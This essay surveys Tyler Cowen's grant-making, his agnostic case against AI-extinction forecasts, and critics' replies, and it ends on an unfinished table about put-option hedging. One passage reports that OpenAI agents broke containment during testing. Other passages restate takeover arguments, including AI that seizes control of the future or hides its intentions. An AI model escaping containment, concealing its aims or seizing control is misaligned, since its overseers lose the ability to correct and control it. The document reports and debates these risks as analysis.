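# Tyler Cowen on AI risk, economic growth and the grants of Emergent Ventures

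## Who Tyler Cowen is and what Emergent Ventures funds

Tyler Cowen is an American economist, born in New Jersey in 1962, who holds a chair in economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1987 under the game theorist Thomas Schelling, and his early research covered public goods, welfare economics and the economics of culture. Most of his readers know him from his blog, podcast and columns. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with fellow economist Alex Tabarrok since 2003 and has hosted the interview podcast Conversations with Tyler since 2015. In April 2025 he began a column for The Free Press after about eight years at Bloomberg Opinion.

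Several of Cowen's books are about growth and technology. *The Great Stagnation* (2011) attributed slow American growth to the exhaustion of easy gains, such as those from cheap land and the spread of schooling. *Average Is Over* (2013) predicted that AI and automation would widen income inequality, and *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) made his ethical case for long-run growth. In 2019 he and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, wrote the article that gave progress studies its name. Researchers in the field study why some places and periods advance faster than others, and how to bring about more progress.

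Cowen set out his doubts about forecasts of AI catastrophe in a 2023 essay. The debate over such forecasts uses several specialized terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Cowen has suggested that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, already qualified, but many researchers apply a stricter standard. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their makers or users intend.

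He also chairs the Mercatus Center, a think tank on George Mason's Arlington campus. Its director, Benjamin Klutsey, runs it day to day. However, the Mercatus Center (2018) described Cowen as its faculty director, and George Mason University, in *Cowen named to inaugural Time100 philanthropy list* (2025), described him as the center's director. Mercatus favours free markets and lighter regulation. It takes no money from the university or any government, and the Koch family has been a major backer since the mid-1980s. Its revenue in 2025 was $48.3 million. Cowen leads Emergent Ventures, a Mercatus grant programme.

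### How Emergent Ventures chooses people

The programme began in July 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, technology investor Peter Thiel's charity. The Mercatus Center announced fellowships and grants for social entrepreneurs with "zero to one" ideas, Thiel's phrase for making something new instead of copying what exists. More donors followed, and according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants*, Cowen soon had more than $4.25 million, including Thiel's gift.

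An applicant writes a short proposal with a plan, some biographical facts and a rough budget. Cowen told TIME magazine that he reads most of these himself. He discusses those that look promising with a group of informal advisers and then decides yes or no. He said in answers published by the American Economic Association that many proposals also go to outside reviewers, whom he chooses for their knowledge of a technical area. Small grants for early-stage projects are a priority, and the subject "can be anything". He does not advertise because he fears getting too many applications. He gets recommendations almost every day, usually from previous winners.

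The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that winners are exempt from some of the usual obligations of grant recipients, and Cowen's blog posts announcing winners mention no conditions. The money often supports a person more than a project. "General career support" is one of the most common descriptions in those posts.

Some of the money comes in tranches, each set aside for one subject. The post on the 51st cohort lists two archaeology grants sponsored by Yonatan Ben Shimon. Cowen has also announced tranches for science education and science communication. Tranches let donors with a particular interest rely on Cowen's judgement without setting up a foundation.

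Decisions are faster when one person can approve a grant after a short consultation, without waiting for a committee to meet, and applicants spend little time on paperwork that may come to nothing. This approach may also reach people whom a conventional foundation would miss. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, seventeenth cohort* (2021) includes a farmer in Wales who was writing a book on the economic history of American slavery, as well as Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, who wanted to start a think tank related to progress studies, which became the Institute for Progress. A conventional foundation would probably have had a funding category for Watney and Stapp, but it is less clear that one would have had a category for the farmer. Cowen says his aim is to "mobilize talent that otherwise is not discovered or inspired", and George Mason University counted more than 1,000 people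 funded by June 2025.

The programme depends on Cowen's judgement of people. Advisers can warn him against a bad grant, but nobody can outvote him, so the programme has the same blind spots he does. The recruiting adds to the problem. If previous winners supply most of the recommendations and the programme does not advertise, a gifted person who knows no winner and reads no economics blogs has a poor chance of hearing about it. Winners come from many countries, which eases that worry somewhat.

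There is little evidence of the grants' results. George Mason University points to two successes: an early saliva test for COVID-19 and a prison-reform start-up whose data analysis identified more than 150,000 people as safe candidates for early release. The saliva test received money through Fast Grants, a 2020 offshoot that Cowen ran with Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and that made 260 grants. Both are large achievements, but the university employs Cowen and chose these examples from more than a thousand grants. A programme that deliberately takes risks will have some successes even if its founder chooses badly. A fair test would need information that the winners' posts don't provide, about the grants that failed and about what the winners would have done without the money. A sixteen-year-old good enough to impress Cowen might have flourished anyway.

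Volunteers have made the record easier to search. Nabeel Qureshi, who won a grant in 2023, built *EV winners*, an independent directory that matches queries by meaning, so a search for start-up founders also finds people whose entries never use that term. A second unofficial directory, Emergent Atlas' *The full atlas*, lists 1,082 grantees with a line on each.

### The AI grants

AI was a small part of the programme at first. Emergent Atlas lists three of the 57 grantees from 2018 and 2019 under AI. Mayowa Osibodu was building programs to preserve endangered languages, Neil Deshmukh was making apps that identify crop disease for Indian farmers, and Mehdi Nayebpour was working on how to explain AI decisions and what the law might require of those explanations.

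In April 2022 Cowen announced a tranche for AI, intended to find talented AI researchers in emerging economies, according to *Emergent Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The winners of that tranche are hard to identify. Emergent Atlas lists among the 2022 grantees Hector Alberto Diaz Gomez of Peru, for research on a multilingual search engine, and Miguel and Maria Solano, with ties to Colombia, for an AI project called VMind. But it lists them all under the main track, and nothing in their entries connects them to the AI tranche.

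India is a clearer case because Emergent Ventures India has its own cohorts. Its 2026 grantees include Achyut Tiwari, who uses AI to forecast where earthquakes will turn soil to liquid, and Jasraj Budigam, aged 16, who is working on wheelchair controls that adapt to the user. In 2025 it gave Namrata Rajagopal a grant for Exception Raised, a grant programme for AI research in India.

Cowen's Marginal Revolution posts on recent main-track grants run from *Emergent Ventures winners, 45th cohort* (August 2025) to *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (September 2026). Excluding the 48th cohort, these fourteen posts contain 195 entries, some of which cover two or more people. Fifty-five entries, or 28 percent, mention AI, machine learning, foundation models or large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). Emergent Atlas lists 13 people in the 48th cohort, one of whom, Elyas Sepahi,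 works on mathematics and machine learning.

The rule is strict and excludes a grant for autonomous vehicles, another for "agents and general career support", and a mathematics tutoring firm named Aimathic. The share of AI entries varies widely by cohort, from one in 15 in the 49th to six in 11 in the 50th, but it was about as high in the first seven posts (27 of 101) as in the last seven (28 of 94). In the 2018 and 2019 cohorts it was about 5 percent. That figure uses the directory's labels and counts people instead of entries, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in method can't explain a gap this wide.

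| Kind of grant | What the description contains | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | AI put to use in another field, or a product built on it | 24 |
| Research | Study of AI or its effects, or work on models and the data they need | 13 |
| Careers | Career support, or just the name of a field, such as "AI agents" | 10 |
| Safety or ethics | Harms from AI, tests of it, policy on it, or the values it should have | 8 |

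Many of the descriptions are only three or four words long, and another reader would put several of them in different categories. For example, someone who works on "AI and operating systems" could be doing research or building a product.

Several of the applications are in medicine and government. Lorna MacLean in London received a grant in the 50th cohort for AI diagnosis of endometriosis, and Tanish Mantri, a high-school student in Mississippi, received one in the 52nd for AI diagnosis more generally. The three government projects seem to fit Mercatus's interests. Maximilian Jager, from the 46th cohort, is using LLMs to outline the German regulatory code. Jethro Elsden, from the 58th, is studying British regulation with AI, and Benjamin Unger, from the 53rd, wants to measure how well New York's governments perform.

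The research grants lean towards economics and the everyday use of AI. Joe Hazell of the London School of Economics (59th cohort) is working on AI and macroeconomics, and Jake Prokopets, aged 18 (56th cohort), is studying AI and labour markets. Shakti Mb (51st cohort) is looking into how people use AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The grants also fund some technical work. Allan Wandia (53rd cohort) is building foundation models (large, general-purpose models) that learn directly from raw experimental data.

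Cowen's preference for funding people early is clearest in the career grants. Seven of the ten went to people aged 18 or younger. Jal Patel, a 16-year-old from Regina, Canada, received "general career support for AI and biotech" in the 45th cohort. The grant to Pio Borgelt, 17, in the 53rd cohort is described only as "AI". Tara Rezaei, a winner in the 50th cohort, was already at MIT.

The remaining eight grants are for safety or ethics, if those terms are read generously. In the 45th cohort, Adria Moret in Barcelona works on helping LLMs understand animal welfare. The 46th includes Anton Leicht's policy research and Jessie Chen's privacy-preserving machine learning, and the 55th includes Randy Chang's policy writing. In the 56th, Wilhelm Hedenskog of Gothenburg, aged 18, is working on AI evaluations, and Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel in Brussels are working to prepare Europe for transformative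 AI. The 57th includes Nik Verma's legal framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and a project on protection against such agents by Emirhan Demir and Çınar Yıldırım, two nineteen-year-olds from the Istanbul area. None of the fourteen posts mentions existential risk or AI alignment.

The posts are not enough to show that Cowen cares little for safety work. They list a name and a phrase, usually a place, and sometimes an age. They omit the size of each grant, so a travel grant looks the same as a year's living costs, and the eight safety entries out of 55 could account for a much larger or smaller share of the money. They also omit the number of applicants in each field. If few safety researchers apply, perhaps because other funders specialise in their work, Cowen could fund every good one and still end up with eight. The posts don't report results for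 any of the grants.

Cowen said in 2023 that he had funded some alignment work. Outside the fourteen posts, Emergent Atlas lists grants for AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, received one in 2022 for AI safety and other writing. Kaavya Kumar, a sixteen-year-old in Singapore, and Ivan Zhang received theirs in 2024, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received one in 2025. Sevilla's cohort also included Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize, who was funded to measure AI progress. The directory tags Gavin Leech's grant as safety, but Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, sixteenth cohort* (2021) describes it as general career support for a doctoral student in AI interested in personal experimentation.

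Cowen has also given grants to people who later argued with him about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz won one in 2022 to develop a career as an "idea generator and public intellectual", according to Emergent Atlas, and has since disputed Cowen's views on AI at length. Dwarkesh Patel won one the same year for podcasting, and later pressed Cowen on the podcast about why he expects so little growth from AI.

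## The case for radical agnosticism about AI risk

Cowen's critics have mostly argued with one short essay, Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He had touched on the subject in December 2022, three months before it appeared, in a talk at the University of St Andrews. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he mentions the worry that AGI may "pulp us into paperclips", a reference to a stock example of an AI that uses up the world to make them. He called it an interesting historical and sociological question why effective altruists had come to combine that fear with work against malaria. By March he had a full argument, with six premises:

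1. Nobody foresaw where fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead, and nobody can foresee where AI will lead.
2. Every specific scenario for AI, human extinction included, is therefore unlikely.
3. Long argument about the future makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than order.
4. The stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, whatever anyone decides about AI.
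5. AI brings immense benefits and may keep the United States ahead of China.
6. International cooperation to slow AI down is not available.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" while alignment work continues, some of which he has funded. The first three premises are about how likely a catastrophe is and the other three are about what to do, so a reader can accept one half without the other.

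### What people could foresee

Cowen writes that printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also contributed to the Wars of Religion and helped spread the works of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea that these things would follow. Despite the harms, Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He accepts that people can predict the short term, imperfectly. About the longer term, he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known forecaster of AI doom, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, do no better than "your next door neighbor".

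Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the essay almost line by line, doubts that the effects of past technologies were so hard to predict. He argues that someone who watched early humans master fire could have predicted that they would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. That forecast is correct, though it contains no details. Mowshowitz chose it knowing how things turned out, and he only guesses that people in 1440 made good broad predictions about printing. But extinction is also a broad prediction, and Cowen's examples are much better evidence that the details of a technology's effects are hard to foresee than that their general direction is.

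The historical record also could not include a technology that killed everyone, because survivors wrote it. Mowshowitz adds that earlier inventions were tools that magnified what people wanted to do, whereas an AI more intelligent than people could act on its own goals. The printing press also changed society slowly. Most Europeans could have lived out their lives between its invention and the Reformation without noticing much change, so societies had time to adapt that they may not get with AI.

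### From ignorance to a low probability

Cowen writes that "radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He considers extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone can imagine, and thinks its being one of many such possibilities should not impress anybody.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander could not tell what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he tested three readings of it on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

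On the first reading, Cowen relies on a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in past cases of the same kind. He argues that things very rarely kill humanity, so the estimate of AI risk should stay very low without strong evidence. Alexander replies that there is no base rate for alien starships, and none for AI that surpasses humans. A person could count a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and get a rate of about 0 percent. Another could count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species succeeded an older one, say that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, and get about 100 percent. Alexander's history of human evolution is crude, but he only has to show that someone must argue for one comparison over the other, and Cowen had not done so. This is still the most defensible of the three readings, since inventions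 have a long and well-documented record, but its weakness is that none of those inventions could make plans.

The second reading is that death is only one of many possibilities, perhaps a hundred, so its chance is 1 percent. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium and leave, or prefer the heat of Venus. By this method, thinking up another hundred possibilities would halve the risk, which is absurd. The method works only if all the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are.

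The argument also has a simpler problem, which is that the low probability of each scenario doesn't show how dangerous AI is unless we also know how many scenarios end badly. If there were a hundred equally likely scenarios and thirty ended in extinction by different routes, each scenario would have a probability of 1 percent, as distant as Cowen says, but the chance of extinction would be 30 percent.

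On the third reading, a danger that nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the first weeks of COVID-19, when doctors found no studies of transmission between humans and told people to relax. He says that without proof, people should make a best guess, usually from base rates. For example, an untested drug probably does not cure cancer, because most things don't. He is unsure which base rate to use for the starship, but he would not start with a probability of zero.

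Alexander then proposes that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement ("are bloxors greeblic?") should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone with a different number needs a specific argument for it. This rule has the same problem as the hundred scenarios. Take four statements about the future: AI kills everyone, AI leaves people alive but powerless, people stay in charge of very powerful AI, or progress stalls before any of this matters. At most one can come true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but someone totally uncertain about each would have to give all four 50 percent. Splitting the probability evenly among the four gives extinction 25 percent, while splitting it evenly between "extinction" and "anything else" gives it 50. Philosophers call this even split the principle of indifference, and the standard objection to it is that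 the result depends on how one divides the possibilities.

So ignorance alone supports neither Cowen's low probability nor a figure of 50 percent. Alexander's own estimate in 2023 was 33 percent, not 50, and he had reached it by thinking about the question at length. He also cited a survey by Katja Grace in which the median AI researcher seemed to say 5 to 10 percent. He complained that "distant possibility" could mean any of these figures, or 1 percent, and that Cowen had avoided choosing one.

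### How many things have to go wrong

Cowen mocks worry that comes from "a nine-part argument" built on concepts from LessWrong, the forum where much of the case for AI catastrophe took shape. He has a fair point about probability. If an argument has nine independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is about 13 percent.

Mowshowitz rejects this picture of the case and gives a short version of his own. People will build systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are, and easy to copy. Somebody will give such a system an ambitious goal. Gaining control of the future is a good way to achieve almost any ambitious goal, so a system that can gain control will do so, and little about the result will favour human survival. He thinks the details hardly affect the outcome, and that good outcomes are the ones that depend on many specific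 things going right.

Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about whether catastrophe or survival requires a long chain of events. Doubt about each link makes catastrophe less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. Neither writer settles the matter. Mowshowitz argues at one point that a true agnostic should consider all possible arrangements of matter, most of which contain nothing people value. This argument also treats possibilities as if they were equally likely, and it is no better than Cowen's.

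One can defend Cowen as an empiricist. In the essay he appeals to an "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)". The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that any single mind could hold the knowledge needed to plan a society, and the philosopher Karl Popper wanted theories that observation could refute. Someone who thinks this way gives great weight to what has happened and very little to reasoning about machines nobody has yet observed, however tight the logic. On this reading, Cowen calls the risk a "distant possibility" because he refuses to count untested reasoning as evidence, and he deliberately gives no number. That position is respectable, but a government that lets AI development run at full speed is acting as if the risk were small, whether or not anybody puts a number on it. An empiricist should also change his mind as observations come in.

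Hayek also helps explain Cowen's claim that long argument breeds pessimism. Nobody can describe in advance how a society will adjust to a great change, because the adjustment comes from millions of people who each know something different, whereas destruction can be described in one word ("boom!"). A person who keeps imagining the future from scratch will therefore find good outcomes harder and harder to picture, and may mistake that difficulty for danger. Cowen offers no evidence that this has happened to the people who worry about AI, and Mowshowitz says he almost never hears them reason this way. Those who worry argue that human order has lasted because human intelligence maintained it, with no rival intelligence working against it. Even if the bias is real, it only justifies lowering a worried person's estimate by some unknown amount, and Cowen can't derive an estimate of his own from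 it.

### Why go ahead anyway

Cowen imagines a critic asking who would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He says Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant, their own lives fairly safe and no truly radical change in technology. He thought AI was about to end the technological calm, and that the wars and tensions around Ukraine and Taiwan might end the dominance and safety. Since people will face radical uncertainty in any case, he argues, they may as well get some benefit from it.

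Mowshowitz questions how calm those decades really were, given the internet and COVID-19. His better reply takes up the plane analogy: if everyone had to board some aircraft eventually, he would start working on aircraft safety. Cowen's premise rules out keeping the world as it was in 2022, but it leaves room for going more slowly because the uncertainties differ in size. A world with less American power and no advanced AI could be poorer and more violent, but its people would most likely survive.

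The benefits Cowen lists are wider access to intelligence, help with other existential risks, and a longer period of American leadership. He also expects the end of the technological calm to bring benefits that "considerably" outweigh the harms. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can predict even the medium term. He could say that technology has usually done more good than harm and that he expects the pattern to continue, but then he is using a base rate, and he needs to give Alexander a reason for choosing that one.

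On China, Cowen asks why anyone would wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He thinks cooperation is hopeless among countries that can't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz grants that the race may be real but argues that the risk still matters. In his example, which uses figures he does not endorse, humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China does. He says America should then go first, "with heavy hearts", and should not pretend that the 50 percent is close to zero. He also thinks that declaring cooperation impossible makes the race faster and less safe.

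Cowen has continued to make this part of the argument. The summary of his March 2026 Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", is that governments may want to slow down AI but America's enemies won't. In another Free Press column, from the summer of 2026, he recalls answering "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

### What Cowen asks of the worriers

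The Free Press reprinted the essay in May 2023 as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, which brought it a larger audience. That same week, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the technology. Cowen also discussed AI that month on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. He has asked them for a formal model or published papers.

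Cowen is more open to evidence in this request than he was in the essay. If nobody can foresee the future of AI, a model of it would be one more illusion of predictability. By asking for one, Cowen implies that good enough work could change his mind. A model would also help with the dispute over how many things have to go wrong, because its author would have to write down every step and how the steps depend on each other. The probabilities would still be guesses, though, because they concern systems that do not exist yet.

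Cowen told Jon Baskin in an interview in The Point, quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. A reader commenting on Alexander's reply at Astral Codex Ten called this way of talking "null hypothesis football", in which each side treats its own view as the default and waits for the other to prove it wrong. Cowen's objection to empowering the state gives him a reason to put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI, since the controls they want are sure to have drawbacks. Those people put it on him because extinction is permanent.

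### The extinction debate of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Axios also cited estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, up to 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei gave that figure in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction.

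These numbers are in about the same range as those of 2023, and they are opinions about the future, so they don't refute an agnostic. Axios remarks that inside a lab a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is close to what Cowen says about such forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed extinction by 2030 while granting that AI carries many real risks. He considered Coxon credible on what people at the two companies believe, but less so on matters outside Coxon's expertise. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, described Cowen as challenging the worriers to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use.

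A hack by OpenAI agents is a different kind of evidence because it actually happened. Sharp (2026) mentions in *Some of All Fears* that the agents broke containment during testing, though he found the public conversation that September "absurd and irresponsible".

The hack bears on the claim that nobody can foresee where AI leads, though it doesn't establish how likely extinction is. Safety advocates had long warned that capable systems would get past the limits their makers set, and in this case some did. An empiricist who discounts untested reasoning should take the warning about loss of control more seriously than he did in 2023, because one part of that reasoning has now been tested.

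Cowen's premise that the old stability was ending has held up best. His co-author Alex Tabarrok quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at length in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Aaronson thinks that "the Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition, "has already started". He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

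The mathematician Timothy Gowers shares Cowen's ignorance about AI risk but draws a different lesson from it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried to be. He wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem because the stakes are so high. If mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Cowen also supports alignment work, so the two could agree on that. They might disagree about the value of long argument, which Gowers wants more of and Cowen regards as a source of illusion.

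Calls for a slowdown somewhat weaken the practical half of the essay, where Cowen's answer to what could slow AI is "Not much". Foster (2026), in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*, reported that Amodei had published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, Amodei called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". In 2023 Cowen could treat slowing down as the wish of outsiders with no power to bring it about, but by September 2026 it had support from people who run the companies that would have to do it. Even so, a company that slows down alone can lose its place to a rival. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, listed the opponents of a slowdown, starting with the Trump administration, which feared for economic growth, followed by investors.

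Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared the warnings American AI leaders had published since 2024 with their Chinese counterparts' writing and found no equivalent series of essays. He described China as taking note of the warnings at the highest level while continuing to release products. This fits Cowen's premise that no agreement is available, but it is weak evidence, since governments can negotiate over dangers their companies never write about. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet at the White House eleven days after Parekh published.

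## Whether people who fear AI catastrophe should bet against the market

Besides asking for a formal model, Cowen has proposed an easier test of how much people really fear AI, which is to look at what they buy. He thinks anyone who expects a catastrophe should own something that gains value when share prices collapse, and that few if any of these people do.

A short position gains when a price falls. Investors usually take one by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, but their losses have no limit if the price rises. A put option is safer because its holder can lose only what the contract cost. It pays if a share or an index falls below a set price by a set date. A put is out of the money when the set price is below today's price, and deep out of the money when it is far below. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a set price of 60 costs 67 cents. In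 most years the put expires worthless, but if the index drops to 40 it pays $20, about 30 times its cost.

Cowen's argument has four steps:

1. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and thinks share prices do not reflect the danger, should hedge against a crash.
2. Deep out-of-the-money puts are a cheap hedge. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keeping the rest of one's portfolio in ordinary investments.
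3. Most bad scenarios pass through a visible crisis before everyone dies, and the puts would pay then.
4. People who say they fear catastrophe but won't buy the puts probably do not believe in it very strongly.

### How the argument developed

The market argument first appeared on Cowen's blog in a form that concerned bonds. In January 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* shared an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who reasoned that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon. Since rates were low, either investors were right and the technology was decades away, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. The three estimated the potential profit in US government bonds alone at about $1 trillion, and suggested that worried philanthropists borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

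In *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, posted on Marginal Revolution in October 2024, Cowen praised effective altruists for mastering other people's subjects but said he had never met one who understood finance as well. He listed ten of their excuses for not betting against the market, including "Why should I have to gamble?", "Did the stock market predict Hitler and WWII?" and "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" He answered the first by saying that, for someone with their views, such a bet is a hedge, not a gamble. He left most of the others for readers to answer. The question about Hitler has a simple answer. If investors are bad at foreseeing catastrophes, protection against them is underpriced, and someone who does foresee one should buy more of it.

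Cowen found it odd that nobody had told him AI would soon be good enough to explain how to short the market. He also concluded, more broadly, that market prices offer "zero support" for predictions of doom. That claim is about what investors believe, and it could be true even if everyone who fears AI catastrophe owned put options.

Cowen gave the specific advice about puts and yearly spending in August 2026, in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a Marginal Revolution post answering the science journalist Tom Chivers. He wrote, "It is your shorts that reveal your true soul." He suspected that people who would not buy the puts sensed deep down that AI would have real costs but would not turn out so badly.

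### The replies

Chivers's median expectation is that AI will enormously boost the economy, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen has a good answer to the first objection, which is that a person can spend a little on puts and keep everything else invested for growth. His answer to the second depends entirely on there being a visible crisis along the way, and he was unsure how often there would be, writing that "many (most? almost all?)" of the bad scenarios include one. He also thinks nobody can foresee where AI leads, so he has little basis for saying how most AI catastrophes would unfold.

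One critic on Twitter denied that there would be any such crisis, arguing that AI systems would control all infrastructure before anybody worried. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic was already worried. If one person can see the danger now, he argued, other people and investors will see it as evidence accumulates, for example through cyberattacks. To think otherwise is to treat oneself as an oracle and hardly anyone else as one. This reply is strong against someone who expects years of worsening incidents, but weaker against someone who reasons from theory that a capable AI would hide its intentions, because on that view the evidence that would persuade investors never arrives.

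Cowen added that if the world ends suddenly and the puts never pay, the buyer has lost nothing, since the money came out of savings. That is true only if the buyer would otherwise have left those savings untouched. A person who expects to die soon might prefer to spend the $10,000 now or give it to alignment research.

In the same post, Cowen dismissed several objections raised by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If people worried about AI can't tell which shares to short, Cowen said, the risk they fear is not very systemic. If they can't tell when the trouble will come, he said, they can still buy some puts, and they don't need ten-year contracts. A buyer can replace a one-year put with a new one when it expires. However, each new put's strike price is based on the market at the time. If an index lost 15 percent a year for five years, it would fall by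 more than half, but one-year puts with strike prices 40 percent below the index's level at purchase would never pay out.

Effective altruists have also pointed out that share prices might not fall. Companies run by AI could trade profitably with one another while people lost control of the future, and shareholders would look richer than ever until the catastrophe. Cowen's point about early crises does not apply to this case. A person who expects either a boom or a disaster could profit from any large move by buying puts and also call options, which pay if prices rise above a set level.

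In September 2026, Yglesias said the investment advice he had heard from safety advocates was mostly bullish. "Buy Nvidia" had made him good money, and he thought a job at Anthropic with stock-based pay would have done so too. Some of the most worried people he knew recommended out-of-the-money calls on index funds. He argued that the belief that AI will transform the economy matters more to an investor than the chance that it kills everyone, so the real opposite of the safety advocates' position is that AI is a bubble. He found it "a little embarrassing" that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

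Cowen had already called long positions "easy bets" in August, because shares offer a normal return for their risk even if the owner's theory is completely wrong. That objection applies to Nvidia shares but not to the calls, which expire worthless unless the market rises a long way. People who buy the calls are risking money on the belief that AI will be transformative, but not that it will be deadly. Some bullish bets have also lost money. Cowen noted in The Free Press that Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

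### What share prices did in the autumn of 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were a partial test of whether puts can pay before any disaster. Over the weekend before Monday 14 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman endorsed, and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. That Monday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.5 percent and Nvidia fell 3.4 percent, according to Tribune Chronicle's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), but more of the shares in the index rose than fell. AI was not the only cause of the drop. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) also mentions higher oil prices, inflation worries and an expected rise in interest rates.

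The index closed at 7,670.84 on 29 September, slightly above its level before the warnings. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) records a fall of only 0.2 percent that day, despite reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus warned of existential risks and that OpenAI had shelved a model over safety.

Much larger falls followed in November, for other reasons. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the fall to the cost of AI infrastructure and the prospect of regulation. Two weeks later, the S&P 500 dropped another 3.7 percent in a sell-off that erased the technology-heavy Nasdaq's gains for the year (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P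 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*).

Investors seem to have cared more about threats to AI companies' profits than about threats to humanity. This partly supports Cowen, since a market that can fall 4.4 percent over data centres would surely react to a real AI disaster. But it counts against the idea that spreading worry is enough to make the puts pay. None of these falls would have triggered a put set 40 percent below the market, although puts usually gain resale value when traders are nervous, so a holder could probably have sold at a profit in November. The autumn's events also suggest that puts may pay when safety advocates get their way, because a forced slowdown would hurt AI companies. Put holders who fear AI would then profit just as the world became safer in their view.

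### When the puts are worth buying

A put that pays 30 times its yearly cost breaks even if it pays in one year out of 30, a yearly chance of 3.3 percent. Consider someone who puts doom at 1 percent a year, close to Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent within a decade. If a visible crisis would come first in half of those cases, this person has a 0.5 percent chance each year of being paid because of AI. The expected payout from AI on $10,000 of puts is then $1,500.

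That understates the value of the puts, because they also pay out in ordinary crashes. If those happen in 2.5 percent of years, the total chance of a payout is 3 percent and the expected payout is $9,000. This is slightly less than the puts cost, a small loss that people accept on most insurance.

| Who buys, and what | Yearly chance of being paid | Payout per dollar | Expected payout on $10,000 |
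|---|---|---|---|
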